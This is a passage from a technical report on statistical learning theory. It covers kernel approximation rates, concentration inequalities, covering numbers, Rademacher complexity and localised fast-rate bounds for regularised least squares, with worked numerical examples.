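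For f* = 1 and the kernel min(x, x′), the power −2 is exact. When λ is small, f_λ(x) is close to 1 − exp(−x/√λ), whose squared distance from the target is √λ/2 and whose squared norm is 1/(2√λ). At norm R, the squared distance is therefore about 1/(4R²), or 0.0025 for R = 10. The linear ramp used earlier to show that H comes arbitrarily close to f* gives 1/(3R²), the same power of R with a slightly larger constant.

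### Sobolev kernels

Eigenvalues and source exponents are awkward to check for a real problem. They become concrete when the RKHS is a Sobolev space of order t, as it is for a Matérn kernel. On a periodic domain, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalue at frequency ω is of order ω^(−2t). About ω^d of them have frequency below ω, so μᵢ is of order i^(−2t/d), and the capacity exponent is p = d/(2t). The source sum weights the squared coefficient at frequency ω by ω^(2tβ). A finite sum means that f* has tβ square-integrable derivatives, so a target of smoothness s has

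β = s/t.

Fischer and Steinwart establish this translation for s < t on bounded domains with a smooth boundary, if the input density is bounded above and away from zero. For s > t, the target may also have to satisfy boundary conditions.

A function on an interval that jumps from 0 to 1 has smoothness s for every s < 1/2. Cucker and Smale point out that their bounds therefore apply to classification, where the target may be the indicator of a set. For such a function, D(λ) falls almost as fast as λ^(1/2) when t = 1 and almost as fast as λ^(1/4) when t = 2.

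In the running example, D(λ) falls only like λ^(1/2), even though the constant function f* = 1 is infinitely smooth and the RKHS of min(x, x′) is a Sobolev space of order 1. This happens because every function in this RKHS is zero at x = 0. Relative to that constraint, f* has a jump at the boundary, so the exponent is the one for a jump, (1/2)/1.

At equal λ, a smoother kernel gives a larger error because β = s/t is smaller. For s = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, λ^(s/t) is 0.01 with t = 2 and 0.1 with t = 4. However, the same λ gives each kernel a different frequency cut-off. The function f_λ mostly retains frequencies with ω^(−2t) > λ, which are those below about λ^(−1/(2t)). This cut-off is 10 for t = 2 and 3.2 for t = 4. With t = 4, lowering λ to 10⁻⁸ raises the cut-off to 10 and reduces the error to 0.01.

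The error is of order ω^(−2s) in the cut-off ω, whatever t is. This is the classical rate for truncating a Fourier series. Girosi, in *Approximation Error and Approximation Theory*, derives it for functions of one variable by multiplying and dividing each dropped squared coefficient by its frequency to the power 2s. A kernel of the wrong smoothness is therefore a smaller problem than β alone suggests, as long as λ can be chosen to compensate. *Convergence of Gaussian process regression* (2021) shows that with a suitable λ the learning rate remains optimal whenever t ≥ s/2, which is again the condition β ≤ 2.

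### A Gaussian kernel of fixed width

If the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²)) has a fixed width h and f* has only finite smoothness, the source condition fails for every β > 0. Smale and Zhou prove that the distance from such a target to a ball of radius R does not fall like any power of R. If it did, f* would lie in an interpolation space between L2 and the Gaussian RKHS. That RKHS is contained in the Sobolev space of order m for every m, so f* would have smoothness close to θm for some fixed θ > 0 and every m. It would then be infinitely differentiable, contrary to assumption.

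The frequency argument shows what happens instead. Extend f* from the domain to the whole of d-dimensional space and delete all frequencies above ω. The deleted part contributes a squared error of order ω^(−2s). The remaining function has a squared RKHS norm of at most a constant times exp(h²ω²/2), because the Fourier transform of the kernel decays like exp(−h²ω²/2). Choosing ω so that h²ω² = log(1/λ) gives

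D(λ) ≤ C[√λ + (log(1/λ))^(−s)],

and the logarithmic term dominates. Lin and Reimherr (2025), in *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms*, obtain this logarithmic rate from the Fourier description of the RKHS. For s = 1, halving the bound requires squaring λ, for example from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ and then to 10⁻¹². With a Sobolev kernel of order 2, the first of those steps alone would divide the bound by about 32.

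The exact power of the logarithm is unsettled. Smale and Zhou's original estimate gives a squared error of order (log R)^(−s/2) for the ball. Dommel and Lakshmanan (2025), in *Uniform convergence for Gaussian kernel ridge regression*, take R = λ^(−1/3) to obtain D(λ) ≤ C(log(1/λ))^(−s/2), and they conjecture that the correct order for the ball is (log R)^(−2s). The calculation above does not rule out such an improvement, because f* has many extensions from a bounded domain and simple truncation need not use the best one.

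If D(λ) is logarithmic and λ falls like a power of n, the error falls only like a power of log n, which is too slow to be useful in practice. However, λ can fall faster. Smale and Zhou argued that slow approximation is tolerable because the logarithm of the covering number of a Gaussian ball grows only like a power of log R, so the radius can be exponentially large. They concluded that reaching an excess risk of ε takes a number of examples of order ε^(−1−(2d+2)/s), which is polynomial. But they treated the bound M on |f(x) − y| as a constant, when over a ball of radius R it grows in proportion to R, so their argument suggests the rate but doesn't establish it.

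Later proofs avoid the difficulty. Dommel and Lakshmanan let λ shrink exponentially and prove polynomial rates at fixed width, both in L2 and for the largest error at any point. Lin and Reimherr take log(1/λ) proportional to n^(2/(2s+d)) and, under an assumption on the eigenfunctions, obtain the best possible rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)), which is also the order of (log(1/λ))^(−s) for this choice. If the conjectured faster approximation holds, log(1/λ) of order n^(1/(2s+d)) would make D(λ) equally small. The right size of λ is therefore less certain than whether an exponentially small λ can work.

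Such a λ can cause numerical problems. For s = 2, d = 1 and n = 10,000, with the unspecified constant set to 1, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Fitting the function requires solving a linear system whose matrix is the kernel matrix plus nλ on the diagonal. Its largest eigenvalue is of order n and its smallest is about nλ, so their ratio is of order 1/λ, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Double-precision arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so rounding errors can be much larger than the nλ term.

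### Letting the width shrink

An older remedy is to narrow the kernel as data accumulate. *Fast rates for support vector machines using Gaussian kernels* (2007) uses widths that depend on n for classification. For regression, the main results are those of Eberts and Steinwart (2013), in *Optimal regression rates for SVMs using Gaussian kernels*. (An SVM, or support vector machine, with squared loss is the regularised least-squares method of this report.)

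To see why narrowing helps, replace f* by a local average of itself, with Gaussian weights of width proportional to h. In terms of frequencies, averaging multiplies the component at ω by a factor exp(−ch²ω²), where c is a constant. This has two effects:

- The factor differs from 1 by at most a constant times (hω)^s when s ≤ 2, so the squared error is at most a constant times h^(2s). For larger s, a weighted combination of several averages achieves the same order.
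- If c is at least 1/4, the factor cancels the growth of the RKHS norm at high frequencies. The squared norm of the average is then at most a constant times h^(−d).

The regularisation error for width h therefore satisfies

D(λ) ≤ C(λh^(−d) + h^(2s)).

The logarithm disappears because the width now sets the cut-off frequency, at roughly 1/h. With λ = 1/n and h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), both terms equal n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Eberts and Steinwart obtain the learning rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)+ξ) for any ξ > 0. They bound the approximation error using the modulus of smoothness, which measures how large the finite differences of f* over short steps can be. *Optimal Learning with Anisotropic Gaussian SVMs* (2018) reduces the extra factor from n^ξ to (log n)^(d+1). *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines* (Hamm and Steinwart, 2020) replaces d with the box-counting dimension of the set on which the inputs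 lie, which can be much smaller.

For the same s = 2, d = 1 and n = 10,000, this recipe gives λ = 10⁻⁴ and h = 0.16, which cause no numerical trouble. However, it adds a second parameter, h, whose best value depends on the unknown smoothness. Shrinking h also makes the unit ball of the hypothesis space richer, which raises the sample error.

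## Sample error: from one function to a whole class

The sample error depends on how far the empirical risk Rₙ(f) can be from the true risk R(f). If we fix f in advance, Rₙ(f) is an average of independent random variables, and probability theory gives precise bounds on its distance from R(f). Extending these bounds to every function in H at once takes more work and makes them weaker, by an amount that depends on the size of H.

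### One fixed function

Fix f before seeing the data, and suppose that its loss always lies between 0 and 1. The losses on the n training pairs are then independent, with mean R(f) and some variance v, which is at most 1/4. Three classical inequalities bound the probability that |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| reaches ε:

- Chebyshev: v/(nε²)
- Hoeffding: 2 exp(−2nε²)
- Bernstein: 2 exp(−nε²/(2v + 2ε/3))

Chebyshev's inequality is Markov's inequality applied to the squared deviation, whose mean is v/n. The other two come from applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of s times the summed deviations, for some s > 0. Because the deviations are independent, the mean of this exponential is a product of n equal factors. In Hoeffding's case each factor is at most exp(s²/8), so the probability that the average is too high by ε or more is at most exp(n(s²/8 − sε)). Choosing s = 4ε gives exp(−2nε²). The same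 bound holds for averages that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in Hoeffding's inequality.

To get a statement with confidence 1 − δ, we set each bound equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is then at most

- Chebyshev: √(v/(nδ))
- Hoeffding: √(log(2/δ)/(2n))
- Bernstein: √(2v log(2/δ)/n) + 2 log(2/δ)/(3n), after a slight rounding up.

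For n = 10,000 the values are:

| | v = 0.25, δ = 0.05 | v = 0.25, δ = 10⁻⁶ | v = 0.01, δ = 0.05 | v = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chebyshev | 0.022 | 5 | 0.0045 | 1 |
| Hoeffding | 0.0136 | 0.0269 | 0.0136 | 0.0269 |
| Bernstein | 0.0138 | 0.0279 | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

At δ = 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev's inequality is useless because its bound exceeds 1, and two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than that. At the largest possible variance, v = 1/4, it is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality only if δ is above about 0.23. Bernstein's inequality is slightly worse than Hoeffding's at that variance and much better when the variance is small. If v = 0, Bernstein's bound on the deviation falls like 1/n instead of n^(−1/2).

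If |f(x) − y| ≤ M, the squared loss lies between 0 and M². In their Theorem A, Cucker and Smale use Bernstein's inequality to show that the empirical and expected errors of f differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−nε²/(2v + 2M²ε/3)), where n is the sample size and v is the variance of the loss.

### Why the minimiser needs something more

None of this applies directly to the empirical minimiser fₙ, because the learner chooses it after seeing the data.

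Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, explain the failure in terms of bad samples. For each fixed function, Hoeffding's bound fails on a set of samples with probability at most δ, but this set can differ between functions. With 1,000 functions and δ = 0.05, the expected number of functions that violate the bound on the drawn sample can be as high as 50. Minimising the empirical risk favours functions whose empirical risk is too low, so fₙ may well be one of them. If H contains every function, some function in it fits all the training labels and is wrong everywhere else.

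The inequalities for a fixed function still have two uses here. They apply to fₙ on a fresh test set, because fₙ is fixed by the time the new data arrive. They also give a lower bound on the smallest risk in H. Since fₙ minimises the empirical risk, Rₙ(fₙ) ≤ Rₙ(f_H), and f_H does not depend on the sample. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f_H) ≥ Rₙ(fₙ) − √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

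If the best fit to 10,000 examples has an empirical risk of 0.30, then with 95% confidence no function in H has a risk below 0.287, however large H is. *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning* (Wu and Yang, 2026) proves such bounds for unbounded losses too. It also points out that a moderate sample is enough to show that a model class is inadequate. Showing that fₙ is good is harder because it requires an upper bound on R(fₙ).

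### Finite classes and the union bound

The simplest repair is to make the inequality hold for every function in H at once. Suppose H contains K functions. As in the earlier comparison of 100 values of λ, we can add up the failure probabilities, a step called the union bound. The probability that any of the K deviations reaches ε is therefore at most 2K exp(−2nε²). Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

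|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≤ √((log K + log(2/δ))/(2n)).

This inequality also covers fₙ, since fₙ belongs to H. With K = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.023 at δ = 0.05 and about 0.033 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Reducing the permitted failure probability by a factor of 50,000 therefore increases the bound by only 42%. About twice as many examples would bring it back to 0.023.

The bound depends on K and δ only through the ratio K/δ, so multiplying K by some factor raises the bound as little as dividing δ by that factor. Raising K from 1,000 to 50 million at δ = 0.05 also gives a bound of 0.033.

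The earlier split into three brackets shows that the sample error is at most twice the largest deviation over H. Cucker and Smale state as a lemma that if all deviations over H are at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, then the sample error is at most 2ε with the same probability.

In the example, the bounds on the sample error are 0.046 and 0.065. The factor of 2 is somewhat larger than necessary, because one of the two deviations is that of the fixed function f_H, which doesn't need a uniform bound. Using the uniform bound for fₙ and the one-function bound for f_H, each one-sided with failure probability δ/2, reduces 0.046 to 0.023 + 0.014 = 0.037.

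The K functions need not share the failure probability equally. Bousquet and colleagues give each function f a weight p(f), with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow its inequality to fail with probability δp(f). The one-sided deviation for f becomes

√((log(1/p(f)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

This works even for a countably infinite class, but we must choose the weights before seeing the data. One choice is to write each function as a string of bits, in a code where no string is the beginning of another, and give a function with an L-bit string the weight 2^(−L). Simple functions, which have short strings, then get smaller bounds on their deviations. The bound is below 1 only if L is less than about 2.9n, or 2.9 bits per training example.

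Researchers have applied this old argument to large neural networks. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) extends it to language models, whose training tokens are not independent, and replaces Hoeffding's range with a variance term. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes bounds for countable classes as non-vacuous for large networks and sometimes surprisingly tight. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the existing bounds for language models require compressing or quantising the model and assume a finite family of models. A billion parameters stored at 16 bits each take 16 billion bits, so without compression the Hoeffding version would need more than 5.5 billion independent examples to fall below 1.

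### Infinite classes and covering numbers

The union bound treats the deviations of the K functions as unrelated. A thousand near-copies of one function would add log 1,000 to the bound, although their deviations are almost identical. For an infinite class the sum diverges. The solution is to apply the union bound to a finite set of representatives, since functions close to a representative have almost the same deviation.

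The covering number N(H, η) is the smallest number of balls of radius η that cover H. Cucker and Smale measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference at any input. For example, if H is the set of functions f(x) = ax on [0, 1] with slopes a between −1 and 1, then N(H, 0.1) = 10, with centres at the slopes −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9.

Nearby functions must have similar deviations. For squared loss,

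(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)² = (f(x) − g(x))(f(x) + g(x) − 2y).

If |f(x) − y| and |g(x) − y| are at most M, the squared losses of f and g differ by at most 2M times the largest difference between f and g. The same bound holds for the change in the true risk and in the empirical risk, so the deviation between the two risks changes by at most 4M times that difference. The largest difference is the right distance for the empirical risk because functions that are close in L2 can still differ greatly at the n training inputs.

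Now cover H with balls of radius ε/(8M). If the deviation at every centre is below ε/2, then every deviation in H is below ε. Applying Theorem A at the centres, with ε/2 in place of ε, and adding up the failure probabilities gives Theorem B. With probability at least

1 − 2N(H, ε/(8M)) exp(−nε²/(8v + 4M²ε/3)),

every deviation in H is at most ε, where v is now the largest variance of the squared loss over H. Theorem C combines this with the lemma, again halving ε. The sample error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

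n ≥ (8/ε²)(4v + M²ε/3) × [log(2N(H, ε/(16M))) + log(1/δ)].

The size of H and the confidence level are separate terms in the bracket. When H is convex, Cucker and Smale's Theorem C* replaces 1/ε² with 1/ε, for reasons given in the next section.

**A ball in m dimensions.** Let H be a ball of radius R in an m-dimensional space of functions, such as polynomials of bounded degree. A volume argument bounds its covering number. Place as many points as possible in the ball with all distances greater than η. Every function in the ball is then within η of one of them, since otherwise there would be room for another. The balls of radius η/2 around the points don't overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 2R, if η ≤ 2R. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (4R/η)^m points, so

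log N(H, η) ≤ m log(4R/η).

The required n is therefore of order (1/ε²)[m log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)], and the sample error is of order √(m log n/n) at a fixed confidence level. With m = 10, outputs between −1/2 and 1/2, R = 1/2, M = 1, v = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, Theorem C requires about 51,000 examples at δ = 0.05 and about 60,000 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

**A Sobolev ball.** For a ball of radius R in a Sobolev space of order t > d/2, Cucker and Smale use a classical result going back to Birman and Solomyak:

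log N(H, η) ≤ (CR/η)^(d/t),

where C does not depend on R or η. The covering exponent is q = d/t. The required n is then of order

ε^(−2−d/t) + ε^(−2) log(1/δ),

so at a fixed confidence level Theorem C gives a sample error of order n^(−t/(2t+d)). With d = 1 and t = 2, this is n^(−2/5), and halving the error takes 5.7 times the data. With d = 3 and t = 2, it is n^(−2/7), and halving takes 11.3 times the data. The confidence term grows more slowly than the covering term as ε shrinks. If d/t = 1 and 16MRC happened to be 8, the covering term in the bracket would be 80 at ε = 0.1 and 800 at ε = 0.01. Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 10⁻⁶ adds 10.8 in either case.

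Cucker and Smale could not control the constant C. Sharper results now exist for distances in L2. *Entropy of Compact Operators with Applications to Landau-Pollak-Slepian Theory and Sobolev Spaces* (2024) determines the exact leading constant for Sobolev functions that vanish at the boundary, and Allard and Bölcskei (2025) improve the expansion in *Metric Entropy of Ellipsoids in Banach Spaces*. An L2 constant cannot directly replace C in Theorem C, because the theorem measures distance by the largest difference between functions.

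### Measuring the class on the data

Covering numbers in the largest-difference distance take no account of where the inputs fall. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class can fit pure noise at the inputs in the sample. Let G be a class of functions of a training pair z = (x, y), such as the losses of the predictors in H. Draw n independent random signs τᵢ, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The empirical Rademacher complexity of G is

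Radₙ(G) = average over the signs of sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ τᵢ g(zᵢ),

and its average over samples is Rad(G). Conventions vary: Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, put 2/n in front of the sum and take its absolute value, so constants in different papers are not directly comparable.

Bousquet and colleagues show that, for two-class problems where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, Rad(G) equals 1/2 minus the average smallest training error that H can reach on random labels. One can estimate Rad(G) by replacing the labels with coin flips and running the learning algorithm. If the best classifier gets 48% of the coin flips wrong, the complexity is about 0.02. If H can fit any labels, the complexity is 1/2 and the bound is vacuous.

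To connect Rad(G) with the sample error, consider the largest value of R(f) − Rₙ(f) over H. Its average is at most 2 Rad(G), by an argument called symmetrisation:

1. Replace R(f) by the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n pairs. This can only raise the average of the largest difference.
2. Swap the i-th pairs of the two samples. They have the same distribution, so the average stays the same, and we can multiply each difference of losses by a random sign τᵢ.
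3. Separate the two samples. Each contributes at most Rad(G).

The next step is from an average to a bound with confidence 1 − δ. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent variables. If changing any one of the n variables changes the value of F by at most c, then F exceeds its mean by ε with probability at most exp(−2ε²/(nc²)). For losses in [0, 1], replacing one training pair changes every Rₙ(f) by at most 1/n, so the largest difference also changes by at most 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H therefore satisfies

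R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 Rad(G) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is the one-sided Hoeffding deviation for a single function. It bounds the fluctuation around the average and is the only term that depends on δ. The size of the class affects only the average. Since Radₙ(G) also changes by at most 1/n when one pair changes, we can apply McDiarmid's inequality again to replace Rad(G) with Radₙ(G). The last term then becomes 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), and the whole right-hand side is a function of the data.

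Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, verified this chain of steps in the proof assistant Lean 4. The largest deviation over an uncountable class need not be a well-defined random variable, so they require a continuous parametrisation, a condition that textbooks usually leave implicit, and reduce the problem to a countable dense subset.

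### What the data-dependent measure gains

One gain is that the calculation is very short for balls in an RKHS. Let F be the ball ‖f‖ ≤ B. By the reproducing property, the sum in the definition is the inner product of f with (1/n) Σᵢ τᵢ k(·, xᵢ). Its largest value over the ball is B times the norm of that function. In the average of the squared norm the cross-terms vanish, because the signs are independent, and so

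Radₙ(F) ≤ (B/n) √(Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ)).

Bartlett and Mendelson's bound requires no covering number and contains neither the dimension nor the smoothness. For the kernel min(x, x′), k(x, x) = x, so the bound is B√(x̄/n), where x̄ is the mean of the training inputs. With B = 1 and n = 10,000, it is 0.0071 if x̄ = 0.5 and 0.001 if x̄ = 0.01. Functions in this space are zero at x = 0 and can't change much over a short distance, so they can't fit much noise when the inputs are close to zero. A covering number computed over the whole interval [0, 1] would be the same in both cases.

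Replacing the predictors with their squared losses multiplies the complexity by at most 2M, the steepest slope of the loss. If the kernel satisfies k(x, x) = 1, B = 1/2, n = 10,000 and the outputs lie between −1/2 and 1/2, then M = 1 and the complexity of the losses is at most 0.01. The total deviation is then at most 0.032 at δ = 0.05 and 0.046 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

Adding all weighted averages of the functions in a class also leaves its complexity unchanged, as Bartlett and Mendelson show, because a linear expression over these averages is largest at one of the original functions. The infinite class of weighted votes built from a finite class of classifiers is therefore no more complex than the finite class.

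Rademacher complexity also improves what one can get from covering numbers. Theorem C uses balls of one radius. Dudley's entropy integral combines all radii:

Radₙ(G) ≤ (C/√n) ∫₀^∞ √(log N(G, η)) dη,

where C is now a universal constant and distances are root mean squares over the sample. The proof, called chaining, approximates each function by a sequence of centres from finer and finer covers and applies the union bound to the steps between them. The fine covers have many steps, but each step is short and so has a small deviation. For a class of VC dimension V, chaining improves √(V log n/n) to √(V/n). For a Sobolev ball, √(log N) grows like η^(−d/(2t)) as η shrinks, and the integral is finite because t > d/2. The deviation is therefore of order n^(−1/2) for every such ball, compared with n^(−t/(2t+d)) from Theorem C. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, have formalised Dudley's theorem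 in Lean 4, along with an application to least squares, with AI agents writing the detailed proofs from strategies designed by humans.

However, Rademacher complexity can be hard to compute. Finding the function that best fits random signs is as difficult as empirical risk minimisation itself, which is intractable for many classes. Bartlett and Mendelson therefore bound the complexity of decision trees and neural networks in terms of the complexity of the simpler functions that make them up.

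McDiarmid's inequality has the same weakness as Hoeffding's, in that it uses the range of the losses and ignores their variance. Talagrand's inequality is the corresponding extension of Bernstein's. Let U be the largest value of R(f) − Rₙ(f) over H, E[U] its mean and v the largest variance of the loss. In Bousquet's version, which Wu and Yang quote, for losses in [0, 1] and with probability at least 1 − δ,

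U ≤ E[U] + √(2(v + 2E[U]) log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/(3n).

With n = 10,000, v = 0.01, E[U] = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, the terms after E[U] add up to 0.0036, compared with 0.0122 from McDiarmid's inequality. Wu and Yang emphasise that the number of parameters and the input dimension affect these terms only through E[U]. E[U] is the difficult term for neural networks because their VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, which often exceeds n.

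Even with Talagrand's inequality, a bound over all of H must cover functions far from f_H, whose losses can vary much more than those of functions near it. Van der Laan explains that taking the largest deviation over the whole class generally gives a rate no better than n^(−1/2), and that faster rates require local complexities, which measure only the part of H near f_H.

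## Faster sample-error bounds when the variance shrinks with the excess risk

Bounds on the largest deviation over all of H cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/2), because even a single function's empirical risk typically differs from its true risk by about √(v/n), where v is the variance of its loss. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) point out in *Local Rademacher complexities* that Rademacher averages of a whole class have the same limit on how fast they shrink, even where the true rate is faster.

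The learner only needs to compare functions, however, and most of the noise cancels in a comparison, as it did when we recentred the sample error. Write r(f) = R(f) − R(f_H) for the excess risk of f within H, and rₙ(f) = Rₙ(f) − Rₙ(f_H) for its empirical version. The sample error is r(fₙ). Since fₙ minimises the empirical risk, rₙ(fₙ) ≤ 0, and so

r(fₙ) ≤ r(fₙ) − rₙ(fₙ).

The right-hand side is the deviation of one average, that of the excess loss (f(x) − y)² − (f_H(x) − y)² at f = fₙ. Van der Laan explains the gain with a thought experiment in which fₙ is a fixed function. The deviation is then about the standard deviation of the excess loss divided by √n. If the variance is at most c·r(fₙ) for some constant c, we get

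r(fₙ) ≤ √(c·r(fₙ)/n), and therefore r(fₙ) ≤ c/n.

A small excess risk implies a small variance, which in turn forces the excess risk to be smaller still. The Bernstein condition states the requirement in general. For some c and some γ between 0 and 1, every f in H must satisfy

Var(excess loss of f) ≤ c·r(f)^γ.

The same algebra then gives (c/n)^(1/(2−γ)). The rate is n^(−1/2) for γ = 0, which only requires bounded variance, and n^(−1) for γ = 1. For fₙ, which depends on the sample, the bound also depends on the size of H.

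### Squared loss over a convex class

For squared loss and a convex H, the condition holds with γ = 1, and the proof has two steps. The first is the inequality from the discussion of fixed hypothesis spaces, that the squared L2 distance ‖f − f_H‖₂² is at most r(f) when H is convex. The second applies the earlier factorisation of a difference between two squared losses, which here gives

(f(x) − f_H(x)) × (f(x) + f_H(x) − 2y).

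If no error |f(x) − y| exceeds M, the second factor is at most 2M in absolute value. The variance is at most the mean square, so

Var(excess loss of f) ≤ 4M²‖f − f_H‖₂² ≤ 4M² r(f).

With M = 1 and n = 10,000, the average excess loss of a function with excess risk 0.01 has a standard deviation of at most 0.002. For a function with excess risk 0.0001, the bound is 0.0002.

Only the first step uses convexity. Cucker and Smale remark that this step also holds for any H that contains f*, because f_H is then f* and r(f) equals the squared distance from f to f*. Van der Laan extends the argument to other losses. If the loss has slope at most L in the prediction and r(f) is at least b‖f − f_H‖₂² for some b > 0, the condition holds with c = L²/b.

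### From the condition to Theorem C*

Functions with a large excess risk may have large deviations, but they also have more room before the learner mistakes them for f_H. Cucker and Smale therefore bound a ratio,

(r(f) − rₙ(f)) / (r(f) + ε).

For a fixed f and 0 < α ≤ 1, the ratio reaches α only if the average excess loss is at least α(r(f) + ε) below its mean. Bernstein's inequality with variance 4M²r(f) bounds the probability of this by exp(−α²nε/(8M²)), whatever r(f) is. The variance part of the exponent is

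nα²(r(f) + ε)² / (8M²r(f)),

and since (r(f) + ε)² ≥ 4r(f)ε, this is always at least nα²ε/(2M²). The other part of Bernstein's inequality only reduces the constant.

To cover all of H, take balls of radius αε/(4M) in the largest-difference distance. If the ratio is below α at a centre, it is below 3α throughout the ball. With probability at least

1 − N(H, αε/(4M)) exp(−α²nε/(8M²)),

the ratio is therefore below 3α for every f in H. Setting α = 1/6 makes it less than 1/2, which rearranges to

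r(f) < 2rₙ(f) + ε for every f in H.

At fₙ the first term on the right is at most zero, so r(fₙ) < ε. This is Theorem C*. For convex H, the sample error is below ε with probability at least

1 − N(H, ε/(24M)) exp(−nε/(288M²)).

The price of the linear dependence on ε is the constant 288, which is 8 × 6².

For a comparison, let H be the functions with values between 0 and 1 in a ten-dimensional space, with outputs also between 0 and 1. Then R = M = 1 in the covering bound for m dimensions, and the variance of the loss is at most 1/4. At δ = 0.01, the sufficient sample sizes are:

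| ε | Theorem C | Theorem C* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 58,000 | 211,000 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 0.001 | 928 million | 34 million |

The two theorems require the same number of examples, roughly 920,000, at about ε = 0.027. For larger ε, the theorem with the slower rate requires fewer examples, so the faster rate doesn't help someone who has 50,000 examples and relies on these constants.

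### Localisation and its fixed point

Theorem C* still covers the whole of H at a single fine scale. Localisation restricts attention to the part of H where fₙ must lie. Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, describes the idea as an iteration. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, and let H(r) be the set of functions in H with excess risk at most r. Talagrand's inequality bounds all deviations of loss differences within H(r), with probability at least 1 − δ, by

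U(r) = K[φ(r) + D(r)√(log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/n].

Here K is a constant, φ(r) is the average of the largest such deviation, and D(r) is the L2 diameter of H(r), measured on the losses. We start with r₀ = 1, so H(r₀) = H. Since fₙ and f_H both belong to H(r₀), the excess risk of fₙ is at most r₁ = U(r₀). So fₙ lies in the smaller set H(r₁), and applying the bound again gives r₂ = U(r₁). After N rounds, the failure probability is at most Nδ.

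For a class with a few parameters, U(r) is roughly √(Ar), with A proportional to the number of parameters divided by n. If A = 0.001, the successive bounds are 1, 0.032, 0.0056, 0.0024 and 0.0015, approaching 0.001, the solution of r = U(r). The first round gives the slow rate √A, and a few more rounds bring the bound within a small factor of the fast rate A.

Modern proofs go straight to the fixed point. Van der Laan's guide organises them in three steps: the inequality r(fₙ) ≤ r(fₙ) − rₙ(fₙ), a bound on deviations that adapts to each function's variance, and the solution of the resulting inequality. The measure of size is the local Rademacher complexity ψ(ρ), the average over samples and random signs of how well excess losses with L2 norm at most ρ can fit those signs. Before computing it, one subtracts the mean from each excess loss and adds all multiples between 0 and 1 of the results,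 a step that makes ψ(ρ)/ρ non-increasing. The critical radius ρₙ is the smallest ρ with

ψ(ρ) ≤ ρ².

With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H then satisfies

r(f) − rₙ(f) ≤ C[σ_f b + b²], where b = ρₙ + √(log(1/δ)/n)

and σ_f² is the variance of the excess loss of f. The constant C depends on the range of the losses. Under the Bernstein condition with γ = 1, σ_f is at most √(c·r(f)). Setting f = fₙ gives r(fₙ) on the left and its square root on the right. An inequality such as r ≤ b√r + b² can hold only if r is at most about 2.6b², and so, with a new constant,

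r(fₙ) ≤ C[ρₙ² + log(1/δ)/n].

The confidence term now decreases at the rate 1/n. The size of the class affects the error bound through ρₙ², for which van der Laan collects known upper bounds. Their orders of magnitude are given below, with M and the norm bounds treated as constants.

| Class | Squared critical radius |
| --- | --- |
| VC dimension V | (V/n) log(n/V) |
| Linear predictors that use k of P inputs | (k/n) log(eP/k) |
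| Functions of bounded variation on an interval | n^(−2/3) |
| RKHS ball with capacity exponent p | n^(−1/(1+p)) |

The last row has a short proof. Take the unit ball of an RKHS whose kernel has eigenvalues μᵢ, and write f = Σᵢ bᵢeᵢ in the eigenfunctions. The ball requires Σᵢ bᵢ²/μᵢ ≤ 1, and the local restriction requires Σᵢ bᵢ² ≤ ρ². Together they imply that Σᵢ bᵢ²/min(μᵢ, ρ²) is at most 2. The correlation of f with the random signs is Σᵢ bᵢZᵢ, where each Zᵢ has mean square 1/n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a local complexity of at most

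√((2/n) Σᵢ min(μᵢ, ρ²)).

Without localisation, the sum would be Σᵢ μᵢ. Localisation caps each eigenvalue at ρ², which reduces the contribution of directions in which the ball is long. If μᵢ = 1/i², the capped sum is close to 2ρ, and the fixed point is ρₙ² = 0.0054 at n = 10,000 and 0.00025 at n = 1,000,000. The complexity of the whole ball is about 0.013 and 0.0013 at the same sample sizes. Replacing the functions with their squared losses changes only the constants.

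Bartlett and colleagues credit Massart with the variance assumption in this setting and with the first general fixed-point bound for noisy problems. The quantities in Massart's bound depend on the unknown distribution, so they cannot be calculated from a sample. Bartlett and colleagues replace them with Rademacher averages over functions close to the empirical minimiser and show that the resulting empirical fixed point is within a constant factor of the true one. For kernel methods, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are enough to compute the empirical fixed point.

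### Covering a Sobolev ball at scale √ε

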